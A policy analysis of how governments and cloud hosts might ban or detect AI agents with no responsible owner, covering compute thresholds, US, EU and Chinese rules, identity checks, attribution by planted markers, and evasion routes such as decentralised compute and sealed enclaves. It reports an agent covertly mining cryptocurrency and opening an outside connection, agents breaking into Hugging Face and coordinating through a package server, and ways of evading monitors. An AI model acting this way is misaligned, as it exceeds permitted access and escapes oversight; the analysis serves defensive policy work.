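
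### Why training thresholds miss agents

Many AI rules apply only above a certain amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a processor. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later dropped, controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. These limits apply to the few companies that can afford to train the largest models.

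Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it. A common approximation is two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) the model processes, so a model with 30 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10^10 operations per token. An agent that processed 10 million tokens a day would use 6 × 10^17 operations a day. At that rate, one agent would take about 46,000 years to reach 10^25 operations, and a thousand agents together would take about 46 years.

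Limits on the size of a computer cluster have the same problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 10^20 operations per second from proposals for regulating training. A high-end GPU performs about 10^15, so a cluster of that size has roughly 100,000 GPUs, but an agent can run its own model on one or a few. Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect better algorithms to keep reducing the computing needed to train a capable model, so the models below any fixed threshold will become more useful to agents.

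A computing threshold low enough to cover a single agent would also cover every small business that runs a chatbot. Agents with and without owners can use the same amount of computing, so a ban has to depend on who is responsible for the account.

The 2024 cloud proposal would require a host to report a foreign customer's transaction if it could result in the training of a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The host would not have to report an agent that only downloads and runs a finished model, because that involves no training.

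### What American rules would reach

The proposal began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued on January 19, 2021. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud providers, but did not itself place any duty on the providers. The department published its proposal on January 29, 2024, adding duties from a Biden order on AI that Trump has since revoked. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version.

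If it took effect, the rule would hinder some unaffiliated agents without banning them. Providers would record each customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment and the IP addresses used to access the account. They would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, but usually not of American ones. An agent has no nationality, so its treatment would depend on whose name was on the account. The department could also prohibit or restrict accounts for a foreign person or an entire foreign jurisdiction if it had reasonable grounds to find malicious cyber activity. That power comes close to a ban on supply, but it would not cover an agent that only sells blog posts and has no foreign person behind it.

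The Department of Commerce (2024) based the proposal partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for dealing with threats from abroad. A ban that also covered domestic agents on American servers would probably need a new act of Congress.

The Remote Access Security Act addresses a different gap. US export law controls shipments of advanced chips but generally allows a foreign customer to rent the same chips through the cloud. In a 2009 opinion, Commerce decided that a company supplying computing power is not the exporter of what its customer makes with it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The House passed the bill, which would let the department control remote access as well, by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and has not become law. In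 early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but the Remote Access Security Act was not among those named.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) applies to access "by a foreign person" where the Commerce Secretary finds that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. An agent that nobody runs is not a person. The bill could cover an agent that a foreign company runs, but only after the Commerce Department wrote regulations specifying which technology and uses need a licence.

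The U.S. Senate's version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives, as an example of a dangerous use, renting American hardware to train AI that evades human control through deception. It covers only customers linked to certain countries, including China and Russia, and its powers would expire after ten years. It would not cover an unaffiliated agent that was merely running, unless someone from one of those countries was behind it.

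*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, creates a voluntary system for developers to show powerful models to the government before release. It states that its section on these models does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new ones. Because this disclaimer applies only to models, it neither creates nor rules out a ban on hosting. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI agents to break into computers. Prosecutors could pursue a person who released such an agent, but the order provides no way to act against an agent with no person responsible for it, and it places no duty on the host.

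Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026, and it is now before the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would require large platforms to admit agents that act for a customer, and the companies providing those agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission. The June draft defined an eligible agent as one "expressly authorized by a user", within limits that the user can revoke (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). That draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million American customers.

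An unaffiliated agent has no user and would gain no right of entry, but it would still be free to rent a server and use any site that let it in. The bill's definition is still useful drafting because it makes affiliation depend on a documented permission that somebody can withdraw.

Two of the bills that followed the Hugging Face breach come nearer to controlling agents directly. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a large developer to block accounts or shut down a model. That would stop an agent from buying inference from the developer, but not from running an open-weight model on a rented machine. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported on September 3 that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler were introducing the other bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Gottheimer compared the idea to a driver's licence for every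 agent, but the bill described in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* directs a standards agency to write guidance for finding and cutting off agents on an organisation's own network. A host could use the guidance, but the bill as described would not require it to refuse anyone.

Companies could adopt rules faster than legislatures could pass laws. Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* quotes a platform's terms that give agents no "legal eligibility" to use its services and make their users solely responsible. The terms are written as if every agent has a user, and they do not expressly ban agents without one. No cloud host is known to have a policy that expressly bans such agents, although ordinary contracts may let a host close an account with false details.

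### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models broad enough to cover them, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Transparency rules for systems that deal with people have applied since August 2, 2026. Duties for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

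The Act therefore formally covers an unaffiliated agent, but it is hard to find anyone who must obey it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) divides the duties between the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the agent and the deployer who puts it to use. A company that only rents out a server is none of these. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that regulators can divide responsibility between clearly defined human roles, and that agents make this assumption harder to sustain. If an agent has no provider or deployer left, only the model's developer may still have duties, and those concern the model in general.

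China's internet regulator and two other government bodies issued the country's main policy on agents, a set of joint opinions, on May 8, 2026. The opinions, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, call for officials to "explore" platforms where agents would register, with digital identities and information about their developers. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where agents may operate and could require filing, testing and recalls. Entertainment and office agents would face lighter rules, mostly self-assessment and supervision by platforms. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* describes regulatory developments in July 2026 on agents and two other subjects as part of a shift toward more detailed rules.

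The May document does not forbid hosting an unregistered agent. If China made registration compulsory and required hosts to check it, the result would be close to a ban, since an agent with no developer or owner could hardly register. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts already consider compute quotas, credit limits and shutdown mechanisms enough to contain runaway agents, but these controls depend on a host or operator who can apply them.

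### Reaching hosts in other countries

A government can give orders to hosts on its own territory. To influence a host elsewhere, it needs control over something that host wants.

American cloud providers sell wholesale capacity to foreign resellers. Under the 2024 proposal, the providers would have to ensure that these resellers ran identity checks, and drop any that did not comply. The Commerce Department could demand a copy of a reseller's procedures, to be delivered within ten days. A ban on unaffiliated agents could use the same contracts to reach foreign companies that resell American capacity, but it would not reach those that own their machines.

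The United States has a longer reach through chips because its export rules apply to American-made items wherever they are, and to some foreign products made with American technology. The House bill could therefore affect a data centre in Asia that had never dealt with an American cloud company. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 already requires a licence for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. An operator can also need a licence before it starts using chips already on site for such a company, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

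That rule would be hard to copy for unaffiliated agents because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and an agent has none. A single agent also uses far less computing power than these controls target, and it may not need an advanced chip. A chip licence could instead require the data centre's operator to identify a person accountable for each customer, but that would only cover operators who want controlled chips.

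The EU uses access to its market to get foreign companies to follow its rules. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that its AI Act covers providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are based, and systems whose outputs people use there. A hosting ban could likewise apply to any foreign host that serves local customers, and a large host with local offices would probably comply. A small host with its own machines, no controlled chips and no local customers would have little to lose by ignoring it.

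## Checking customers and tracing agents to accounts

If a ban requires an answerable person behind every account, each host has to find out whether there is one. The host can ask for a name at sign-up, verify it, monitor how the customer uses the machine, investigate anything suspicious, suspend the account, report it, and try to stop the same customer from returning through a reseller. None of these steps directly detects that an account has no person behind it, so the host has to combine several kinds of weak evidence.

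### Sign-up and verification

At sign-up, a host collects a name, an address, contact details and a source of payment. A completed form does not prove that the details are true or that a person entered them. British law requires companies to declare their real owners in a public register, but Findley, Gullo and colleagues point out in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022) that companies did not have to provide proof. For example, one entry named "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven".

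Verification compares the customer's details with something harder to invent, such as a passport or a national electronic ID. It can show that a real person with that name exists and, if they must log in or appear on camera, that they took part in opening the account. It can't show that this person controls the software or will still be around in six months, so a paid nominee with a genuine passport would pass.

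A host could better test whether the named person is in control by asking them to stop and restart the machine. This would be good evidence only if it required something the agent doesn't have, such as the person's electronic ID or a physical security key. Otherwise, an agent with the account's password could do it alone. The host would also need to repeat the check from time to time, because owners die, lose interest and change jobs.

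Some people in finance propose "Know Your Agent" schemes, which would extend customer checks to software that acts on someone's behalf. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats these schemes as one part of deciding who remains accountable when an agent spends money. A counterparty would want to know who authorised a payment, what limits applied and how to reconstruct the transaction. Blockchain registries could also give each agent a lasting identity and a reputation.

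A host could use such a registry to confirm that it is dealing with the same agent as last month. It could confirm that someone is responsible for the agent only if the registry had checked that person too. Gong assumes that every agent acts for a human or an institution, but an unaffiliated agent does not. These schemes would therefore be most useful for letting ordinary agents prove that they have an owner. A host that accepts cryptocurrency would still have to check customers itself, because it could not rely on a bank to have identified them.

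### How well identity checks work elsewhere

Firms that sell shell companies have a similar task to a host enforcing a ban because, under international rules, they are supposed to identify the real person behind each customer. Findley and colleagues tested these firms by posing as consultants who wanted to buy a company. They emailed firms around the world to ask the price and which identity documents they would need. They made 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 firms in 2010–11, and about 5,400 approaches to a larger pool of firms in 2020–21.

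In the first round, 8.7% of approaches led to an offer to set up a company without identity documents. Most firms never answered, and 22% of those that did asked for no identification. Ten years later, 10% of approaches led to such an offer, even though governments had tightened their rules since the first round. The two pools of firms differed, so the small increase may mean nothing, but there was no sign of improvement.

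Strict rules only modestly predicted whether firms complied. A score for the strength of regulation in 2010 explained about 17% of the variation in compliance across jurisdictions. Firms in offshore centres complied more often than those in rich countries, despite the centres' reputation for secrecy. A buyer had to approach more than 25 offshore firms on average to find one that asked for no documents, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. American firms rarely replied, but more than 40% of those that did were willing to skip identification.

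These numbers are discouraging for a ban because an agent can easily apply to many hosts. If 10% of hosts skipped the check, and each application were independent, an agent would have a 65% chance of finding a host that didn't check within 10 tries and an 88% chance within 20. Halving the share to 5% would still leave a 64% chance within 20 tries. Hosts might check more reliably than firms that set up shell companies, since some of those firms' customers pay for secrecy, or less reliably, since many hosts sell servers through automated sign-up pages.

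Banks have been under pressure to check customers for much longer. In a related experiment, the researchers set up 12 real shell companies and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms to open accounts for them, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Some of the companies came from places associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, while others looked harmless. Under international rules, banks should look harder at risky customers, but Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that banks barely distinguished between the two groups, if at all. Signs of terrorist financing did lead to more refusals and more unanswered requests.

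About a third of the replies that asked for more documents did not say they had to identify the company's real owner, so papers for any representative might have been enough. A host that made the same mistake would let through every nominee. The banks' responses also did not depend on how much money a customer might bring, so Findley and colleagues suggested that the banks were following routines instead of weighing risk against reward. If hosts behave the same way, telling them to look harder at suspicious customers may achieve little. A fixed list of checks for every account would be cruder, but a regulator could at least test whether hosts carried it out, perhaps with fake customers like these.

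Denmark's experience with web addresses is more encouraging. In November 2017, the registry for .dk addresses began checking its customers' identities. Danes prove who they are with a national electronic ID, which the registry compares with official records of people or companies. Punktum dk, the company that runs the registry, says it assesses the risk of foreign customers and requires documents from those it finds to be higher risk. DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* reports that suspected scam shops on .dk addresses later fell from 3,075, or 6.73% of all active shops, to 475.

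DIFO, the body responsible for the .dk domain, produced those figures itself, and they don't show how many of the scammers switched to addresses outside .dk. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that some spammers switched to Russian addresses after China began requiring paper forms, a business licence and an identity card for .cn addresses in December 2009. Denmark also had an advantage that a hosting ban would lack, because one registry controls every .dk address and a customer it refuses cannot get one elsewhere. A customer refused by one host can try thousands of others whose machines would suit an agent equally well.

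### Watching how customers use their machines

After sign-up, a host can see how much computing power a machine uses, when it is active and where it sends traffic. An unaffiliated agent might run day and night, make regular requests to a model provider and pay from a cryptocurrency wallet, but many ordinary businesses run software that does the same. Usage can suggest that software is making the decisions, but it is very weak evidence of whether a person is responsible for that software.

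*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of the AI agent model ROME, describes an incident during training that shows both the value and the limits of this kind of monitoring. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to explore the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept coming back at irregular intervals, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their records of the training runs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted GPUs from its training to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let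 somebody control the machine remotely.

The firewall flagged harmful activity that the developers had missed, but the traffic alone did not show whether an agent, a human intruder or a faulty setting was the cause. The developers identified the cause from logs that only they had. If ROME had been an unaffiliated agent on a rented server, the host would have received the same alert but would have had no customer to ask for the logs.

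### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a host has one million customers, and 100 of them are unaffiliated agents. It uses an automated test that catches 90% of these agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated agents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other customers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All customers | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

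Although the test sounds accurate, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, because agents are so rare that the 1% of other customers who are wrongly flagged far outnumber them. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If the host suspended every flagged account, it would cut off 111 legitimate customers for each agent. If an employee instead spent half an hour reviewing each flag, the work would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

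A test that caught every agent would add only 10 correct flags. Lowering the false-flag rate would help much more. At a rate of 0.1%, the host would wrongly flag about 1,000 customers, or 11 for each agent it caught. For half of its flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one customer in 11,000.

Combining two tests can reduce the number of customers wrongly flagged as agents. If a second test had the same accuracy and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 81 agents and about 100 other customers would fail both. In practice, the two tests would probably misjudge many of the same customers. For example, a small shop that runs automated backups all night and never reads its email could look ownerless on almost any test.

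The host could also test only accounts that already look suspicious, for example because a victim has complained or the contact details have stopped working. If there were 10,000 such accounts, including 80 of the 100 agents, the same test would produce 72 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. That workload is manageable, but the host would not test the other 20 agents.

At the same rates, a small host with 2,000 customers would wrongly flag about 20 of them and would probably have no unaffiliated agents, so its staff might soon learn to ignore the alerts.

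All these rates are invented. The real ones would be hard to measure because calculating the share of unaffiliated agents that a test catches requires known cases, and none have been confirmed. A host could run its own agents with false customer details and count how many its staff found, although actual unaffiliated agents might behave differently.

### Investigating a flag

The easiest way to investigate is to contact the customer. An email reply is weak evidence that the customer is human, because language models write emails well. The reply is much stronger evidence if the customer also logs in again with an electronic ID.

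An automated request of this kind could reduce the number of false flags before any employee reviewed them. Suppose that 95% of the 9,999 wrongly flagged customers responded and passed the identity check, and that none of the 90 agents could. The host would be left with about 590 accounts instead of 10,089. But about 500 of these would belong to ordinary customers who were on holiday, had changed their email address or had forgotten about the server. An agent with a cooperative nominee would also pass the check.

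When Denmark's domain registry, Punktum dk, detects misuse of a web address, it contacts the customer and completes a full identity check if it has not already done one. It reports that the abuse usually stops, or the site closes, soon afterwards. In one recent year it contacted customers and web hosts nearly 1,000 times and suspended only 12 addresses under its terms. Contact works because somebody reads the message, so a host dealing with an unaffiliated agent can expect to suspend much more often.

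Investigators also need the authority to stop the activity they trace. On June 27, 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a software package server as a message board, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. They had found the right agents and knew who was responsible for them, but they underestimated the danger.

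### What Hugging Face could see

Many investigations would start with a victim rather than a host's own monitoring, and the victim may be able to tell little about where an agent came from. In its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. It used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. But it did not know which model the agents used, or whether a company hosted that model or the attackers ran an open-weight one themselves.

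Tracing the accounts involved would have led to the wrong people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents used Hugging Face users' login details, which they had found exposed on the internet. They also launched part of the attack from an application on Modal, a cloud company. A Modal customer had left the application open, allowing anyone on the internet to run code on it, according to a statement by Modal's chief technology officer quoted in Willison (2026). That customer could have passed every identity check and answered every email without having any part in the attack.

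OpenAI had the missing information but did not know it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 16 whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On July 20 it contacted Hugging Face again to have some exposed login details cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then, a week after the break-in had ended, that the attackers were its own agents.

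A single organisation was behind a large number of agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. A victim who treated each of those 700 as a separate attacker would have had hundreds of cases to solve instead of one.

### Tracing an agent through its model provider

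Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to link an agent's observed behaviour to the account behind it by connecting information from victims and model providers. They call this task agent attribution. A victim can see an agent's messages or attacks, but not the account that pays for its model. The provider can see the account and everything the model reads and writes, but doesn't know which of its many sessions is causing the harm.

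One proposed way to trace an agent to an account is to put a marker in something the agent will read. Suppose an agent is running a scam by text message, and an investigator takes over the victim's side of the conversation and mentions a made-up reference code. The agent passes the message to its model, so the code ends up in the model provider's logs next to the account's details. The investigator then gives the provider the code and the approximate time. The provider searches its own logs for a match, so the investigator never sees other customers' conversations. The provider can then warn the account holder, suspend the account, or hand over the details through a legal process.

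This is harder when the investigator can't contact the agent. The investigator then has to put the marker somewhere the agent is likely to go next, such as in a file on a server that it will probably scan. If the investigator guesses wrong, the agent never reads the marker and the search finds nothing.

A code works well if nobody is trying to hide the agent. In the experiments, the provider's search found every code planted in a conversation or a hacking exercise. But an operator trying to avoid detection can have other software rewrite each message before the model reads it, which may remove the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use less obvious markers, such as a topic, a tone or a habit of speech. The investigator secretly picks several markers from a long list, each common but unusual in combination, and works them into the text. The provider uses a classifier, a program trained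 to recognise the markers, and reports any session that contains enough of them.

The table shows the results with five markers. The provider reported a match when it found at least three of them in a conversation, or at least four in the other two settings. In the column for targeted rewriting, the operator knew the full list of possible markers and tried to remove each one.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
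|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rephrasing did little to weaken the method except in conversations, where targeted rewriting also defeated it most of the time. Using more markers helped, and with nine in each conversation, the provider still found 84.7% after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which would make a scam harder to run. In the hacking exercises, agents solved fewer tasks when software rewrote what they read.

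The experiments were more controlled than a real investigation would be. A language model wrote the conversations, and the false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The base-rate problem also applies here. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search period, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting, which required six of nine markers, had a false-match rate of 0.2%. It would produce about 20 wrong matches but find the right conversation only 79% of the time. An investigator who could mark the same agent twice might do better. If the errors were independent, only two or three wrong accounts would match both times at the original setting, and the right one would match both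 times in about 93% of cases. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for staff to review, so a match should not lead to an automatic suspension.

The method works only if a provider has a log to search. This can include logs for open-weight models that a company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI runs for its customers. If an agent runs its own model on a rented or stolen machine, the method fails because no provider records the model's inputs. The host knows which account rents the machine but would not normally see those inputs, so an investigator would have to start with network addresses and work back from one host to the next, as in an ordinary hacking case. Unaffiliated agents trying to avoid shutdown have a good reason to run their own models, so the method may miss many of the agents that a ban is mainly meant to stop.

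Even a correct match identifies only an account. If the agent was stealing inference, that account would belong to the victim of the theft. If the account is the agent's own, the provider can close it without knowing whether anyone is behind it, but would have to consult the customer's identity check to find out whether the agent is unaffiliated.

### Suspending, reporting and stopping a return

A host that suspends an account should pause the machine and keep a copy of its disk for a while. Deleting everything would destroy evidence, and perhaps the property of a customer who was only slow to reply. A pause can also help the host tell whether a person is using the account. Someone whose online shop has disappeared will probably complain within hours, while nobody may notice the loss of an unaffiliated agent. Silence doesn't prove that the account belonged to an agent, though, because the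 owner of a forgotten server won't notice either. The host would need a fast way to restore service to people who can prove who they are, since some of them will be losing money.

Reporting lets a regulator see patterns that no single host can. Three hosts might each suspend an account under a different name, and their reports might show that the same wallet paid for all three. Reports are useful only if hosts investigate first. A host that forwarded all 10,089 flags from the earlier example would pass its base-rate problem on to the regulator. Findley and colleagues quote a similar complaint from the president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international anti-money-laundering rules, that most banks and companies make sure forms are complete but pay too little attention to the real risks.

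A suspended customer can return through a reseller, a company that rents machines in bulk and rents them out to its own customers. The original host sees only the reseller's account, and checking the reseller confirms that it is a real business with a real director but doesn't identify its customers. The host could require resellers by contract to identify their customers, record who used each machine and when, and check new customers against a list of suspended ones.

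Comparing names would catch few agents, because an agent can get a new one through a nominee or a false document. Payment sources and copies of the software on the suspended machine may be better clues, but neither is reliable, since a new wallet costs almost nothing to create and many unrelated customers install the same open-source agent. Long chains of resellers make tracing even harder. If each reseller kept usable records for 90% of its customers, a host could trace only about 73% of accounts through a chain of three.

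## Where an agent refused by one host can still run

A host that refuses an agent controls only its own machines. The agent, or a person helping it, can still try a host in another country, a decentralised compute market, someone willing to act as the customer on its behalf, privately owned hardware, or a machine used without its owner's consent. The table compares these options for an agent that needs one small server or one GPU.

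| Substitute | Capacity | Price | Reliability | Dependence on people | What authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host in another country | Very large | Ordinary market price | Good | The host's staff | Press the host through chips, resale contracts and market access |
| Decentralised compute market | Hundreds or thousands of GPUs per network | Often advertised below the ordinary price | Uneven | Machine owners and the market's developers | Give orders to both; ask issuers to freeze stablecoins |
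| Human or company front | Whatever the front can rent | Ordinary price plus a fee | Good until the front quits | Complete | Fine or prosecute the front |
| Privately owned hardware | Small at each site | Purchase, then electricity | Fair | Whoever houses and repairs it | Seize it, after finding it |
| Machine used without permission | Possibly large, but scattered | Free to the agent | Poor | No willing helper needed | Warn the owner, who can clean or disconnect it |

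### Foreign hosts and fronts

Foreign hosts are the closest substitute because they sell the same product. ABI Research counts 558 data centres in 2025 run by "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, and forecasts more than 2,200 by 2035. Ordinary web hosts add many more, and any of them could run an agent that buys its inference elsewhere. Distance hardly matters, because an agent may already wait several seconds for each answer from its model, while a signal takes about 73 milliseconds to travel between Amazon's data centres on the two American coasts.

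Scarcity may be a bigger obstacle than the law for an agent that needs its own GPU. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 on one-year contracts. Capacity for rent without a contract had sold out. A shortage probably helps a ban, because a host with a waiting list loses no revenue by refusing a doubtful customer. If prices fell and machines stood idle, the same host would have more reason to accept that customer. Some foreign hosts, known as bulletproof hosts, advertise that they ignore complaints and police requests.

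A front gives an agent access to the ordinary market, including hosts that check identities carefully. The example agent with a surplus of $5 a day could pay a front $100 a month, or about $3.30 a day, and still cover its costs. But the front controls the account and can close it, or demand more money once the agent depends on it. The front is also a person or company that a court can punish, so of all the substitutes, fronts are the one ordinary law enforcement can reach most easily. Since the front earns only a small fee, the penalty doesn't have to be large to deter it.

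### Decentralised compute markets

On a decentralised compute market, many owners rent out machines through shared software, usually for cryptocurrency. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, describes computing that anyone, or even an automatic contract on a blockchain, could buy without an account or the consent of any company or jurisdiction. Existing markets are more modest, and Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only.

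Akash, which matches owners of spare servers with tenants, had an average of 58 active providers and 334 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, and tenants used 84 of those GPUs, according to figures from the research firm Messari in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. GPU capacity had fallen by more than half in three months. AMBCrypto later reported 217 available GPUs. Akash reports more than 1,000 GPUs for 2025, which may have been true before the drop.

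Tenants paid Akash's providers $253,250 in that quarter for an average of 583 active leases, or about $4.80 per lease per day. That is close to what the example agent pays for hosting, so many tenants are probably renting small servers. Akash also had about 9,300 idle processor cores, enough to run more than 4,600 agents at two cores each if the agents bought their inference elsewhere.

Other networks report larger numbers, though some are hard to believe. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company, credits the Render network with 5,600 active GPU nodes and revenue of $38 million in January 2026. Blockworks Research's *Financializing the AI Supply Chain* estimates that the whole sector earns about $80 million a year on blockchains. It values the sector's tokens at about $7.5 billion and Render's at 630 times revenue. On those figures, Render could earn at most about $12 million a year. Noda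 (2026) reports 2025 revenue of $127 million for the Aethir network, which also exceeds the sector estimate, but Aethir may take much of its payment off the blockchain. Its co-founder says in MPost's *Aethir’s Mark Rydon On The DePIN Boom, Enterprise‑Grade GPUs* that its GPUs are in nearly 300 data centres and that most of its clients are large AI companies. An unaffiliated agent cannot use machines reserved for those clients.

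Akash and Render advertise low prices, but machines may not be available. Plisio's *Akash Network Explained* puts an H100 on Akash at about $1.40 an hour in June 2026, compared with about $4.33 on demand elsewhere, and BlockEden.xyz gives $1.75 for Render. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe trying to rent one GPU on Akash. They could not get an H100 or the newer H200, gave up after waiting hours for a gaming card, and judged the network "basically not ready for any workloads".

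Even at $1.40 an hour, an H100 costs $33.60 a day, more than the example agent earns. Allen and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s can run DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. That would cost about $540 a day, which only a very successful agent or several agents splitting the cost could afford. Running a small model on a budget GPU is far cheaper. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) gives a price of $0.15 for such GPUs on the rental marketplace vast.ai until mid-May 2026, which comes to $3.60 a day if the price is hourly.

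These markets suit agents better than they suit AI companies. Training a large model requires machines to exchange huge amounts of data, and the public internet is too slow for that. Running a finished model (inference) needs much less communication, and Allen and colleagues consider it a promising use of these networks when deadlines aren't tight. In March 2026 Akash launched a service that sets up an AI agent with one click, and TokenPost reported that daily leases then grew faster. Most of those agents presumably have owners, but the service would be just as convenient for an agent without one.

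Authorities can influence these markets even though they are called decentralised. A regulator could write to all 58 of Akash's providers, most of them probably data-centre operators, and to Overclock Labs, the company that created the network. American officials have already classed services that mix cryptocurrency to hide its origin as money transmitters, arguing that maintaining such a service amounts to running a regulated business. A government could try the same argument against people who maintain a compute market. The companies that issue the stablecoins USDC and USDT also freeze tokens in response to sanctions, as Allen and colleagues point out, although an agent could hold a different token.

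This influence may weaken as the number of suppliers grows. In February 2026 Akash (2026) opened a trial of Homenode, which lets people rent out gaming GPUs from home. If it became popular, the regulator would have to deal with thousands of households in many countries instead of a few dozen businesses.

### Machines whose owners cannot look inside

Spore.fun's agents ran in trusted execution environments, which change what a host can do to obey a ban. The processor isolates the customer's program from the operating system and from anyone with physical access to the machine. It can also issue a signed certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside.

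A host renting out such a machine can't see whether the customer's program is an agent or an ordinary database, and can't alter the program to limit its spending. If the host suspends the account and keeps a copy of the disk as evidence, the copy may be unreadable. The host can judge the customer only by the identity check, the payments and weak clues in how the customer uses the machine.

The host can still turn the machine off. Sealing protects a program's secrets and keeps others from tampering with it, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine keeps running. Hu and Fangting therefore go too far, at least for a single machine, when they write that responsibility for a sealed agent spreads across model providers, chip makers, compute networks and token holders, "none of whom can stop it". An agent survives a shutdown only if it has a copy or a backup elsewhere. Hu and Rong make the stronger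 case that agents could move between machines on a decentralised market as prices and availability change.

A ban that punished only hosts with actual knowledge of an agent would fail on sealed machines, because the host cannot see what runs inside them and could truthfully deny knowing. Requiring hosts to check a customer's identity before renting out a sealed machine would work better than expecting them to monitor it afterwards. Banning hosts from offering sealed machines would hurt many lawful users. Allen and colleagues report that nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum already depend on this kind of trusted computing.

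A host could also use attestation to refuse any program it didn't recognise, but customers with secret code would object to revealing that code. Allen and colleagues describe a way round this in which a language model inside the sealed area inspects the code and publishes only a verdict. They leave open how reliable such audits would be, especially against code written to fool the model. Even a perfect audit would not show whether an agent is unaffiliated, because copies of the same open-source agent produce the same certificate whether or not anyone is responsible for them.

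### Private hardware and stolen computing

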